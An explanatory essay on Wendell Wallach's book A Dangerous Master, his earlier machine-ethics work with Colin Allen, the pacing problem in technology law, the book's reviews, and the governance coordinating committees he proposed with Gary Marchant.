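# Wendell Wallach's A Dangerous Master and the Proposal for Governance Coordinating Committees

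## Wallach's path from moral machines to the governance of technology

*A Dangerous Master* (2015), by the ethicist Wendell Wallach, is about technologies that develop faster than societies learn to oversee them. It covers artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, geoengineering and the extension of human life. Writers on the subject call these emerging technologies because their uses, benefits and risks are still hard to predict. In the same year, Wallach and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, proposed governance coordinating committees as a remedy. Each committee would follow a single technology, look for gaps in its oversight and bring together the companies, agencies and researchers already involved in governing it, without acting as a regulator.

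Before he turned to these questions, Wallach helped start two computer consulting companies, then handed them to their employees so that he could write. He then joined a new working group on technology and ethics at Yale, as he recounted in *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher later known for his work on superintelligence, had started the group with Bonnie Kaplan, and Wallach became its chair within about two years. It met at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, which was his academic base for many years afterwards. By the time the book came out, he was also a senior advisor to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute that issued a press release about the book, *A Dangerous Master* (2015). He has since co-directed a program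 on AI and equality at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a nonprofit in New York.

### Moral Machines

Wallach met Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition, at a conference in Baden-Baden. With Iva Smit, a psychologist and consultant, they began to ask how a computer or robot might make moral decisions. In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) sorted the possible methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. Wallach and Allen organized their book *Moral Machines* (2009) around the same scheme. (Oxford University Press dates the printed edition to February 2009; Wallach cites it as 2008.) Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher, were working on the same problem under the name machine ethics, which became the field's usual name. Machine ethics is about what machines do and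 how to build them so that moral considerations count in their choices, whereas computer ethics had dealt with what people do with computers.

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, begin their case for machine ethics with an engineering problem. Hundreds of engineers in different companies build the parts of a complex system, and none of them may fully understand how the whole will respond to inputs that nobody planned for. A program that unknowingly does harm is no more morally to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but people still get hurt. If the designers cannot foresee every situation, the machine has to be able to recognize that an option would hurt someone and choose accordingly.

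Their own example is minor, a refused fuel purchase. Allen drove from Texas to California without using a certain credit card, then tried to buy fuel with it near the coast. The card company's computer classified the purchase as suspicious and flagged the account, and he had to phone a human agent to get the flag removed. The three authors then ask how we would feel if an automated medical system refused someone a life-saving operation. *Moral Machines* gives a larger example, the US power blackout of 2003, when control software at power plants began shutdown procedures and left almost no time for people to intervene.

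None of this depends on whether a machine can have a mind. Allen and colleagues disagreed about that and instead took up the practical question of how to get machines to act as if they were moral agents.

Wallach and Allen placed every tool on a chart with two axes, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. A hammer has neither. A thermostat has a very little of each, since it responds to the temperature without anyone's help. Machines with what they called operational morality are further out, and their designers can foresee nearly every situation and program the right response in advance. Machines with functional morality are beyond those. They meet situations their designers did not foresee, and must themselves identify and weigh the morally relevant features. Full moral agency, of the human kind, is at the far corner. Allen (2010), in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, warned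 against treating these as strict categories.

A care robot shows the difference. If it only brings an elderly patient her pills at eight each morning, its designers can list what might go wrong, such as an empty bottle or a closed door, and operational morality is enough. But if it moves about the house and takes part in her care, and one morning she refuses the pills, it has to decide whether to insist, wait, or call her doctor against her wishes.

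A top-down designer would give the robot rules or a whole ethical theory. The moral commitments are then explicit, and the robot can give a reason for its decision. But in this case "respect her wishes" and "protect her health" conflict. Replacing them with a single principle, such as the utilitarian one of producing the greatest good for the greatest number, removes the conflict but creates another problem. Wallach observed in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that the computer would need extensive knowledge of the world, of human psychology and of the effects of its actions. Allen called this a "computational black hole", meaning that the machine could never gather and process all the information the principle requires.

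With bottom-up methods, the robot learns without written rules, through trial and error and rewards for good behavior, somewhat as a child does. It might become quite good at telling a passing mood from a settled refusal, and could respond sensibly to a case it had never met. The drawback Allen saw is that it is often unclear why a complex system produced a particular outcome, so if the robot let the patient skip her pills on Tuesday, her family might never learn the reason.

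The hybrid combines the two, and Wallach and Allen thought something like it would be necessary. Training gives the robot sound immediate reactions. A slower process then reviews the results against explicit principles, and if the patient has come to harm, the robot retrains its reactions or revises the principles. Allen called this a virtue-based approach, after Aristotle, because it relies on good dispositions that reflection corrects. He compared it with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposed design for military robots, in which a component updates the robot's constraints after a violation. But Arkin took the laws of war as fixed, whereas Allen wanted the principles to be open to revision. A hybrid would also need what Wallach called supra-rational faculties, such as the ability to read faces or to understand that other people have their own beliefs and intentions.

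Wallach and Allen acknowledged that all this was far from working. They judged top-down theories "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions", in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Wallach described the field as highly speculative. Allen admitted that the self-correcting hybrid was perhaps where the project slid into science fiction, and in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011) he still thought machines that follow moral principles were a remote prospect. Asked for working examples in 2019, Wallach told the Future of Life Institute that there really weren't many. In the Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (2024), he called the results of testing that period's language models on basic ethical decisions "pretty mixed" and wanted a human to review the models' decisions.

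The reviewer for Notre Dame thought Wallach and Allen were too pessimistic about rules. Two computer scientists had already programmed a principle drawn from widely shared judgments about trolley problems, in which one must choose whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and their program could explain its choices. The program is a fair counterexample for a narrow class of cases, but it helps little with the patient and her pills, where the hard part is recognizing what sort of case one is in.

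His other complaint, which matters more for what came later, was that by making autonomy central the authors had neglected ways of preventing harm that need no moral machine. An elevator is in effect a driverless train, but it poses no trolley problems because its shaft keeps people off the track. Airplanes carry data recorders, as trucks increasingly do, but few private cars have them, since drivers who own their cars have little interest in recording evidence against themselves. Who owns a machine and who is responsible for it can therefore determine what engineers build. Wallach himself later emphasized this point about institutions.

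Machine ethics also had little contact with a related field, in which researchers on "friendly AI", and later on value alignment, were asking how to make the goals of very capable AI systems agree with human values. These researchers started from superintelligence and worked back, while Wallach and his colleagues started from present machines and expected gradual progress. At the Future of Life Institute's first conference, in Puerto Rico, Wallach found that most of the AI researchers talking about value alignment had little or no idea that machine ethics existed, and he obtained a grant for workshops to bring the two fields together. He remained doubtful about the newer approach. In *Moral machines*, a later chapter, he and the philosopher Shannon Vallor object that its basic concepts, such as utility functions and agent preferences, have no ethical significance of their own.

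### The pacing problem

Marchant approached new technology through the law. He directed a center for law and innovation at Arizona State, where Wallach also became a fellow, according to Wallach's speaker biography in *Beyond Principles and Policy Proposals* (2019). In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he said that technology moves faster than governance and regulation, a difficulty he called the pacing problem. He added that regulators have traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, while new technologies also raise questions of privacy, autonomy and human enhancement that fall outside their remit.

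Marchant had described the problem in 2011 as technology speeding up while the institutions that make law slow down. The public database GenBank held 606 DNA sequences in 1982 and more than 108 million in 2009, and the cost of sequencing had fallen 100,000-fold in a decade. Legislatures take up a small share of the issues before them, often only after a disaster, and may not return to a subject for decades. Agencies have to support each new rule with more and more analysis if it is to survive in court. Courts follow precedent, and a single case can take years. In 2001 a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft business practices that were six years old, and the judges remarked that six years seems like an eternity in that industry.

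The most telling case is the 1958 law in which Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists then thought carcinogens were rare, but evidence soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts ruled that only Congress could do that, and Congress did not act until 1996.

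Marchant's evidence for the two halves is uneven. For technology he had long runs of figures, though a count of DNA sequences doesn't show how much new law is needed. For the law he relied on cases like these and on the testimony of experts in many fields, and scholars dispute how much rulemaking has really slowed. He also granted that delay can be useful, because a rule written too early may lock in an inferior technology. Still, the food law supports the narrower claim that a statute can stay in force for decades after the science behind it is outdated, even when everyone involved knows this, and that claim is enough for his purpose.

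Wallach thought it was hopeless to try to slow science down wherever money or military power was at stake. He looked instead for ways to make oversight more adaptable, such as statutes that expire unless legislators renew them, or independent bodies like the one that manages the internet's domain names.

Much of this depends on the distinction between hard and soft law. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties that a public authority can enforce directly, such as the US Clean Air Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Soft law, which Wallach also calls "soft governance", sets expectations that governments cannot enforce directly. Examples include a professional society's code of conduct and ISO 9000, an international standard for quality management. In *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, Wallach and Marchant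 (2018) prefer soft law where it will work, because its makers can revise it quickly and apply it across borders. They call the difficulty of enforcing it an obvious weakness.

### From one book to the other

In 2006, Allen and colleagues wrote that if moral machines proved to have clear limits, people should stop relying on autonomous systems and have humans intervene more in the machines' decisions. *A Dangerous Master* adopts this fallback and extends it to technologies in which no machine makes decisions.

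In the talk that launched the book, also called *A Dangerous Master* (2015), Wallach presented moral machines as one of many proposals. Engineers could treat responsibility as a design requirement, asking who would answer for a failure just as they ask whether a part will overheat. That question might lead them to build on a different, more controllable platform. Companies could put ethicists on their design teams as working members. Researchers could explore building moral sensitivity into the computer itself, which was the whole program of the earlier book but took up only one sentence of the talk. Wallach then proposed soft governance, with regulation and law for the areas where enforcement is essential, and the committees to coordinate all of these efforts.

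Wallach's approach also changed. For weapons that choose and kill their own targets, he wanted an international principle that machines must not make such decisions, rather than robots with better morals. He thought Arkin a little naive for believing that robots could follow the laws of war outside tightly constrained circumstances. By 2018 he and Marchant were arguing that if the law requires a responsible person or company behind every device, manufacturers will avoid systems whose safety they cannot guarantee. The reviewer of *Moral Machines* had made a similar point about data recorders.

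Basic Books published *A Dangerous Master* in June 2015. The title comes from Christian Lous Lange, a Norwegian peace activist of the 1920s, whom Wallach quotes as saying that technology is a good servant but a dangerous master. The book has fifteen chapters. The early ones deal with prediction, complexity and the pace of change. A long middle section covers engineered organisms, the human genome and the remaking of human beings. Wallach then discusses the forces behind what he calls the techstorm, and ends with remedies, in chapters such as "Terminating the Terminator", "Engineering for Responsibility" and "Tools for Governance". Sentient Publications reissued the book in paperback in March 2024, with a new preface Wallach wrote in November 2023.

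## The argument of the book and its reception

At the launch of the book in June 2015, Wallach predicted that social disruptions, economic and public health crises, environmental damage and personal tragedies would increase dramatically over the next twenty years, and that new technologies would make them possible. He said he hoped people would act in ways that proved him wrong. He cited as precedents the birth defects caused by thalidomide, the chemical disaster at Bhopal, the meltdowns at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the financial crisis that derivatives helped to cause.

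Wallach gave three reasons for his prediction of harm. People increasingly rely on complex systems they barely understand. Innovation is accelerating, while legal and ethical oversight falls further behind. Many different things can also go wrong, from someone making a pathogen in a home laboratory to cyber conflict or the unfair distribution of a new treatment. His prediction covers only the harms, and he granted that people develop nearly all of these technologies because they expect the benefits to far outweigh the risks.

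### Why complex systems fail

A complex adaptive system has many parts that keep adjusting to one another. Financial markets and all living organisms are examples. Under pressure such a system can reach a tipping point and reorganize itself into a different form. It also has emergent properties, which none of its parts have. A person is conscious, for example, though no single nerve cell is. An engineer therefore can't predict everything the system will do by studying its parts one by one, and most of these systems are also connected to others.

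Wallach listed five reasons why complex systems fail. People may be incompetent or break the rules, as in the BP oil spill. The design may have flaws, as at Chernobyl. Several things may go wrong together even though nobody has done anything wrong, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called a normal accident. Planners may underestimate an unlikely event and fail to prepare for it. Finally, there may be a "black swan", an unforeseen event with a huge impact. Wallach thought the derivatives crisis was partly a black swan and partly the result of poor preparation, since financiers could have asked what would happen if the real estate market collapsed.

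His example of a normal accident is Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor failed in March 1979. By his account, three components failed at the same time. The engineers had worked out a backup for each, but they had never considered that combination, and to find it they would have had to consider a huge number of others. A plant with a thousand parts, for example, has about 166 million possible sets of three.

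Perrow called these accidents normal because, in some systems, they are bound to happen eventually. The parts interact in complex ways that operators cannot understand at the time. The systems are also tightly coupled, which means that a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time, so nobody can stop it to think. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, many health care organizations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. Perrow argued that managers can't fully provide what such systems need, because operators must be free to act on the spot to handle unpredictable interactions, while tight coupling requires central control.

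It is less clear how common such accidents are. Perrow's book came out early in 1984, before Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) judged that these disasters had borne him out perfectly. But Wallach attributed Chernobyl to design flaws. Collins concludes in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* that better incentives and competent management could make many of these systems safer, even if they cannot eliminate normal accidents. The distinction also matters for Wallach's remedy, because better oversight can catch a bad design or a negligent company but probably can't foresee a combination of failures that no engineer can think of in advance.

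### The techstorm

Wallach called the present outpouring of discoveries and tools a "techstorm". He compared it to rain, which is good for spring flowers but destructive if it never stops. He did not commit himself to the claim that progress is exponential, and he noted that scholars tend to doubt the more speculative forecasts. It was enough for his argument that the gap between technology and its oversight was growing. This is the pacing problem that Marchant had described.

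Wallach draws a historical comparison with the Industrial Revolution, according to *Surviving the Techstorm* (2016), Eleonore Pauwels's review in Issues in Science and Technology. Steam power, the cotton gin and better iron production eventually brought great benefits, but a period of child labor, unsafe work and misery for much of the workforce came first.

Wallach also blamed the storm on the belief that every problem has a technological solution. For decades people had heard that technology would lower the cost of health care. Yet US costs were growing by 6 to 8 percent a year, and most analysts, he said, attributed at least half of that growth to medical technology. When a listener objected that scans catch disease early and that people are living longer, he agreed that better medical technology was welcome and limited his complaint to how badly the country spent its money. That complaint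 is fair, but it concerns the American health system more than the pace of invention.

### Between too early and too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma facing anyone who wants to steer a technology. Control is easiest early on, when nobody knows what harm the technology will do, and extremely difficult by the time the harm is plain, because the technology is by then deeply embedded in the economy and social life.

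Wallach rejected this as "simplistic binary logic". He said that every technology has inflection points between too early and too late, when a small change of course can lead over time to a radically different destination. He preferred to act sooner rather than later. Adam Thierer quotes the book's call for "more upstream governance" in *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016), a long review on the Technology Liberation Front blog. Thierer advocates "permissionless innovation", the view that people should by default be free to try new technologies.

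One of Wallach's examples is pandemic flu. Health authorities feared that swine flu or bird flu would mutate and cause a pandemic like that of 1918, which killed 3 to 5 percent of the world's population, so they improved communication and built the infrastructure to catch an outbreak early. Wallach said in 2015 that this had significantly lowered the risk. COVID-19 spread around the world five years later. It came from a different kind of virus, so it doesn't refute his claim about flu, but it makes his broader confidence look premature. The example is also weak because flu is not a technology. The authorities were preparing for a natural hazard they already understood fairly well, so Collingridge's dilemma doesn't arise.

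The other example, the US Supreme Court's 2013 ruling that nobody can patent human genes, is better. Wallach said that people at the time believed patents already covered 44 percent of human genes, and that this one decision had altered the course of genomics. Pauwels thought the ruling wise but only a first step toward balancing intellectual property against open research. The ruling came late, when gene patenting was well established, but it still worked, probably because a court can undo an entrenched legal rule in a day, which it cannot do to a laboratory technique that thousands of people have learned.

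CRISPR, a method that greatly speeds up gene editing, brought an inflection point that people recognized as it was happening. Some called for a moratorium on altering human genetic material, but by Wallach's account, China announced right afterwards that such work had already begun there. So even people who recognize an inflection point in time may be unable to act on it.

Whether people can usually recognize an inflection point in advance depends on what the term means, and Wallach's readers understood it differently. The reviewer for Publishers Weekly took it to mean a period before a technology enters the market, when the public and scholars can still reflect. Anyone can recognize that period, but the technology's harms are still unknown then, so the dilemma remains. Thierer associated the term with the moment when a technology reaches critical mass, which is much easier to date in hindsight.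 Wallach himself used it both for the Supreme Court's decision and for genomics as a whole, and he gave no general way to tell when an inflection point has arrived. In practice, people can probably identify in advance only the points with a date attached, such as a court hearing or an application to sell a product.

Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, used another of Wallach's examples against him in *Riding the Techstorm*. Wallach acknowledged that nobody foresaw that the propellants in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, so no committee would have blocked them. Governments banned them by treaty once scientists had found the damage. (Bailey calls the chemicals hydrofluorocarbons, but they were chlorofluorocarbons.) This is a strong argument against relying on upstream control. But the example also supports Wallach against Collingridge, since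 governments removed a product already in use all over the world.

### Artificial intelligence, responsibility and weapons

Wallach called himself a "friendly skeptic" about machines with human-level intelligence. He liked engineers' can-do spirit but doubted that anyone knew enough about intelligence to build its equivalent, let alone something far beyond it. In the book he complains of a "hype machine" that exaggerates every step. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and its Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy, but in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Techno Sapiens* (2015), he writes that each victory "revealed new layers of complexity". Other experts were also impatient with talk of a "singularity", the point at which machines surpass human abilities. The roboticist Ken Goldberg, in *Countering singularity sensationalism* (2015), compared the fear of it to the nineteenth-century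 American panic over Chinese immigrants.

AI has since advanced much further than his remarks suggest. In his 2023 preface, Wallach recalled that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had 100 million active users within two months, and that its well-organized answers started a debate about whether human-level intelligence had arrived or was near. He still held that the program in no sense understood the depth of meaning in the words it produced. But that objection is about understanding, so it doesn't establish a limit on what such a system can do.

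Wallach assumed that engineers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. They have built a good deal of it by training large models that they only partly understand. This counts against his forecast but supports his more basic worry about depending on systems that nobody fully understands.

Wallach's main concern about AI in 2015 was responsibility. When a device caused harm, its maker was in principle liable. Wallach feared that this liability would weaken as machines acted with less supervision, and he thought responsibility was already becoming diluted in many areas of life. If a self-driving car kills someone, its manufacturer, its owner and the company that wrote the software can each blame the others. He therefore wanted responsibility to be a design requirement.

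Wallach had similar ideas for other fields. Monsanto had bought a company with a gene that stops a plant from reproducing, and after a public outcry it promised never to use it. Wallach thought the gene deserved another look, because a sterile crop is less likely to crossbreed with other plants. The geneticist George Church had suggested giving synthetic organisms a different kind of DNA and metabolism from natural ones. Tiny machines could include a component that a known chemical dissolves. Wallach admitted that these measures depend on responsible scientists and do nothing about bad actors.

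A questioner brought up the Germanwings crash of that spring, in which a pilot had deliberately flown an airliner into a mountain, and asked whether a machine should be able to take over. Wallach agreed that machines could usefully monitor people, but he wanted a trained human to make the final decision.

Wallach wanted an outright ban on weapons that pick and kill their own targets. He doubted that an ordinary arms treaty would work, because an autonomous weapon may differ from any other by only a few lines of code, and an army could add a switch after the inspectors had left. He proposed instead that human rights councils treat such killing as *malum in se*, or evil in itself. People accepted slavery for thousands of years before they put it in that category, so other practices could be added too. He had earlier suggested that the US president declare these weapons a violation of existing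 humanitarian law. The ban he proposed did not cover drones with human operators. He thought they might well kill fewer bystanders than guided missiles, though he objected to their use in countries with which the United States was not at war.

According to Ars Technica's review, carried by MacSurfer, Wallach's reason is that a machine cannot be held responsible for what it does. That reason alone seems too weak. If the problem is that nobody answers for the killing, a law holding the commander responsible would solve it, whereas no such law would make slavery acceptable. Wallach also needs to argue that a machine should not decide to kill even when a person will take the blame. The hidden switch would defeat his principle as easily as it would defeat a treaty, although a strong enough taboo might discourage governments from installing it.

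### What reviewers made of it

Most of the reviews were favorable. The Publishers Weekly reviewer found the book a "thoughtful polemic" and was convinced that too few people ask whether they should do what they can do, but was left uneasy that "the barn door seems stuck open". Scientific American included the book in its *June 2015 Book Reviews Roundup*. Basic Books' page for the book quotes further praise from Kirkus Reviews ("a well-mounted argument"), Nature (a "magisterial study") and New Scientist ("neither alarmist nor affirmative"). Publishers pick such lines to sell books, and these give hardly any reasons for their verdicts.

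Ars Technica's reviewer argues that people can discuss some of the book's subjects, such as uploading a personality into a "mind-file", more calmly because they sound too far off to be worth debating. The reviewer contrasts this with the United States' panicked adoption of mass surveillance after the attacks of September 11, and concludes that once a technology is real it is too late. That view is much closer to Collingridge's than to Wallach's reply to him.

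Pauwels admired the book and shared its hope that citizens would have more say, though she found "a whiff of science fiction" in it. She mainly criticized the chapters on transhumanism, the movement to take human beings beyond their biological limits. Wallach objects there that transhumanists treat human nature as a set of mechanical faults and diseases. Pauwels thought his view of the debate "unduly Manichean", meaning that it divides the debate too sharply into good and evil. She shared his worry about reducing people to their biology, but mainly because it distracts from the social causes of ill health, such as where people live and what care they can afford. Her objection seems more useful than his because it applies to treatments that already exist.

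Thierer had read many books critical of technology and considered this one by far the most thoughtful. His first complaint was that it contains hundreds of questions and few answers. His more serious complaint was that Wallach never says when a technology calls for precaution, or when governments should use enforceable law instead of softer measures. He considered the claim that the accelerating pace of technological change "undermines the quality of each of our lives" the weakest in the book, and found little evidence for it. He noted that Wallach concedes that precaution has drawbacks, including the disadvantage to countries that regulate more strictly than others.

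Thierer offered a rough test under which precaution may make sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Otherwise, he argued, people should learn by trial and error. The test is definite, but it would exclude almost everything Wallach cares about. By the time a harm is probable and immediate, the technology has usually left the upstream stage. Damage to the ozone layer would not have met the test when the first spray cans went on sale. Thierer is still right that Wallach needed some test, because advice to be careful at the right moment is of little use to a legislator deciding about a particular technology.

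Bailey thinks technological progress is much too slow. He accuses Wallach of choosing evidence that suits him, and some of his examples support the charge. Wallach cites a German study that found twice the usual rate of leukemia among children under five who lived within five kilometers of a nuclear plant, but leaves out a French study, prompted by the German one, that found no such link. Wallach also writes that California's eucalyptus forests support few native animals, although a biologist had found them nearly as rich in species as native forest. Bailey is less convincing on fracking. He says that defective well casings contaminate groundwater and that fracking itself does not, but Wallach's list of causes includes failures of that kind.

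Bailey argues more broadly that history contradicts the prediction. People took risks with electricity, cars, vaccines and pesticides, and they now live longer and healthier lives than their ancestors. The record supports this over the long run. Wallach replied in the 2024 Carnegie Council interview that the Industrial Revolution at first made life worse for people who moved to the cities, and that cities took perhaps a hundred years to get proper sanitation. The two claims are compatible, because Wallach is concerned with the people who lived during the transition, which Bailey's comparison of its beginning and end leaves out. Wallach's twenty years would fall in such a period.

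### Wallach's audit, and how to test the prediction

In the 2023 preface Wallach also reviewed what he had got right and wrong. He had expected the cost of clean energy to approach that of fossil fuels much more slowly than it did, because he had not foreseen how far government investment and large-scale production would lower the price. He had not fully covered the rise of digital wealth and the power of technology companies' owners. He now feared that the leading AI companies would steer legislators toward rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. In the interview the next year he added that the book was weak on inclusion, and that he had not expected automation to threaten writers' livelihoods so dramatically.

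Wallach counts the pandemic as something he had anticipated, though without a date. The pandemic is doubtful evidence for his prediction. He mentions the rumor that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, but says that what emerging technologies actually contributed was the mRNA vaccines, without which countless more people would have died. He also reports no clear evidence of a major crisis from the release of a genetically modified organism. The AI harms he describes were still small in 2023. For example, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented.

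Wallach's twenty-year prediction runs to 2035, and he did not say how to measure the result. A fair test would compare 2015 to 2035 with the two decades before, separately for each kind of harm he named, and adjust for growth in population and in the use of each technology. It would also need to define beforehand what counts as a technology making a disaster possible. On a loose definition, air travel made COVID-19 possible, and the prediction could hardly fail. A large rise in several of the categories, traceable to technologies such as gene editing or AI, would confirm the prediction. A single catastrophe would not be enough, because Wallach predicted a general increase. If the rates stayed flat or fell, he would be wrong. Longer life expectancy alone would not refute him, since people can live longer on average while technological disasters become more frequent.

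Wallach made the prediction so that people would prevent it from coming true, which also makes it hard to test. A quiet twenty years could mean either that they did prevent it or that he had exaggerated the danger. Comparing countries or industries that strengthened their oversight with similar ones that didn't would help show which. If both stayed equally safe, the danger was probably smaller than he thought.

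## What a governance coordinating committee would do

In May 2013, at a conference in Phoenix, Wallach and Marchant proposed that each emerging technology should have a committee to serve as its "issue manager". In the abstract of their talk, *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, they called it a Coordinating Committee and suggested robotics or synthetic biology for a trial. They published a book chapter with the same title that year. Their article *Coordinating Technology Governance*, published in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* in the summer of 2015, describes the design at greater length than *A Dangerous Master*, which came out at the same time.

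### The case for a coordinator

Marchant and Wallach write that in the past, a single government agency, together with a limited group of companies and campaigners, could deal with most problems like asbestos in workplaces. But AI and nanotechnology are used in many industries and raise problems beyond health and safety, so no single body can govern all of either field.

*Imagining Governance for Emerging Technologies* (Mathews, Fabi and Offodile, 2022), written for the National Academy of Medicine, quotes this part of the argument with approval. One of its cases is a device that sends a weak electric current through the brain. Psychiatrists in some countries use it to treat depression, but companies also sell it as an aid to concentration, and a medical device regulator oversees only some of these uses. The paper proposes a method that uses case studies and imagined futures as the basis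 for new forms of governance, rather than a coordinating committee.

When no single body can govern the whole field, many bodies govern parts of it. Marchant and Wallach give the example of fracking, on which hundreds of companies, agencies, experts and citizens' groups were issuing studies and demands with no common forum. They say this leads to conflicting recommendations, duplicated work and overlooked good ideas. New law comes too slowly to fix this, because of the pacing problem, so people turn to soft law. But any company, charity or professional society can start a soft-law program, and the programs multiply until someone has to reconcile them with one another and with the law.

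Marchant and Wallach's main evidence is American nanotechnology policy in the 2000s. The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinated the federal agencies. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, issued reports and held meetings through its Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies. The International Council on Nanotechnology brought companies and other interested groups together, and the National Science Foundation funded university centers on nanotechnology and society. The chemical company DuPont wrote a risk framework with the Environmental Defense Fund, and the standards bodies ISO, ASTM and IEEE also worked on safety and governance. Marchant and Wallach grant that this variety was partly a strength, but argue that the efforts never came together and so never reached the "critical mass" that might have made a real difference.

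This shows how crowded the field was, but not what harm the crowding did. Marchant and Wallach give no example of a hazard that everyone missed, or a company that received contradictory advice, for lack of coordination. Their evidence of harm comes from biotechnology, where the legal scholar Gregory Mandel found that the many statutes and agencies had confused companies and the public and slowed development. But Mandel was describing hard law, so his finding supports coordination among agencies more than among voluntary programs.

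Their claim that soft law multiplies has held up much better. A team at Marchant's university, Arizona State, found 634 AI soft-law programs from 2001 to 2019. Tech Monitor reported that about 90 percent of them dated from 2017 to 2019, after the proposal. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a later count of more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards bodies and describes soft-law efforts for AI as overlapping, fragmented and competing.

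Others had also seen a need for coordination. Between 2010 and 2013, the regulation expert Daniel Fiorino proposed a Nano Stewardship Council, a presidential bioethics commission asked for a coordinating body for synthetic biology, and David Winickoff and Mark Brown called for an advisory committee on geoengineering research. Their similar conclusions about different technologies are probably better evidence of the need than the nanotechnology story alone.

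### Functions and limits

Marchant and Wallach compare the committee to an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players without playing an instrument. It would keep track of every significant program for governing its technology and look for gaps, overlaps and contradictions, paying most attention to gaps that pose serious risks. It would also give the interested parties a forum, publish reports and recommendations, and act as a clearinghouse for research on the technology. It would not produce new data, though it might commission reviews if it could afford them.

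Journalists and the public could also turn to the committee as a trusted source. Marchant and Wallach give the example of genetically modified crops. Some concerns about them are legitimate, such as the spread of herbicide resistance or the effects on small farmers. Other claims, mostly from social media, do not fit the scientific evidence. A committee could help people tell the two apart, and could distinguish imminent harms from those that depend on discoveries nobody has made yet.

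Marchant and Wallach also say that the dispute over genetically modified crops became so polarized because no organization had moderated it. Yet the same article describes the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, which ran from 2001 to 2007, as in effect an issue manager for its field and a forum where the parties could deliberate. Perhaps the initiative started too late or did too little, but the case suggests that a forum may not be enough to keep a dispute from becoming polarized.

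The committee's most ambitious task would be to adjust the pace of development. Marchant and Wallach reason that a technology, like an economy, can stagnate or overheat. To speed one up, the committee could encourage joint research funding and shared test methods, or bring companies together to resolve cases where their patents block one another's work. When a product might cause serious social problems, the committee would try to get people to address them before the product's release. In all of this, it could rely only on advice and influence. These may be enough to speed up work that companies already want to do, but they seem much less likely to slow a company that expects to profit by being first.

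In their 2018 paper, Wallach and Marchant added that the committee could score governance programs on their metrics and on whether they meet their own goals. This task is modest but useful, because about two-thirds of the 634 AI programs the Arizona State team examined had no public mechanism for ensuring that they would deliver what they promised, according to the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*.

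In 2013 the proposed committee's mandate was to avoid regulation where possible. The 2015 version required its staff to look for a solution in soft law first, and to turn to legislation only if everything else was impossible or insufficient. The 2018 paper added a step before soft law, which is to see whether engineers can fix the problem or society can settle it by agreeing on a norm. For example, there may be no right answer to how a self-driving car should behave when every option will kill someone, but a society can still decide what it finds acceptable and tell manufacturers.

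The committee could not make rules, and it was not to take over any agency's authority. It could only point out where the agencies' rules left gaps or might work better together.

### How it differs from similar bodies

Marchant and Wallach thought ICON came closest to their design. It held forums, kept an online database of published studies on the risks of nanomaterials, and ran a wiki on how to handle nanomaterials. But it dealt mainly with science and risk management, whereas a GCC would focus more on the laws, standards and voluntary programs that govern a technology.

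A GCC would work in the open and last much longer than the committees of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Those committees consist of 12 to 20 experts with no direct stake in the subject, who meet for a year or two, partly behind closed doors, and write a consensus report. A GCC would deal directly with the parties that have a stake, perhaps hundreds of organizations, and try to narrow their differences without expecting them to agree.

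In 2014, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a federal commission to coordinate robotics policy. Marchant and Wallach instead wanted a committee for each emerging technology, with a council where the committees could compare their experience. They left open whether a committee should be public, private or a partnership.

### Drones in domestic airspace

Marchant and Wallach briefly discuss drones, which illustrate the procedure. A drone that flies safely can still film people in their gardens, so a GCC would first identify the issues and expenses that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flight safety, would not deal with. It would then consult industry, legislatures and advocacy groups about how to oversee privacy and surveillance, and who should pay for that oversight. Since it has to try soft law first, it might start with a code of conduct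 on how long operators may keep their footage. If that failed, the committee could recommend a privacy law to the legislature. The aviation agency would keep all its authority.

A code like this would have little effect on a hobbyist who belongs to no association. A committee would also have overlapped with the work of US agencies, which have held soft-law proceedings on small drones and many other technologies (Thierer, 2022, *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*). To be worth setting up, the committee would have to do something that a single round of meetings does not, such as checking a few years later whether operators had followed the code and whether new uses had made it obsolete.

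### Authority and leadership

Near the end of their 2013 slides, Marchant and Wallach list legitimacy, funding and accountability as unsettled issues, and then ask, "Too complicated? Hopelessly naive?"

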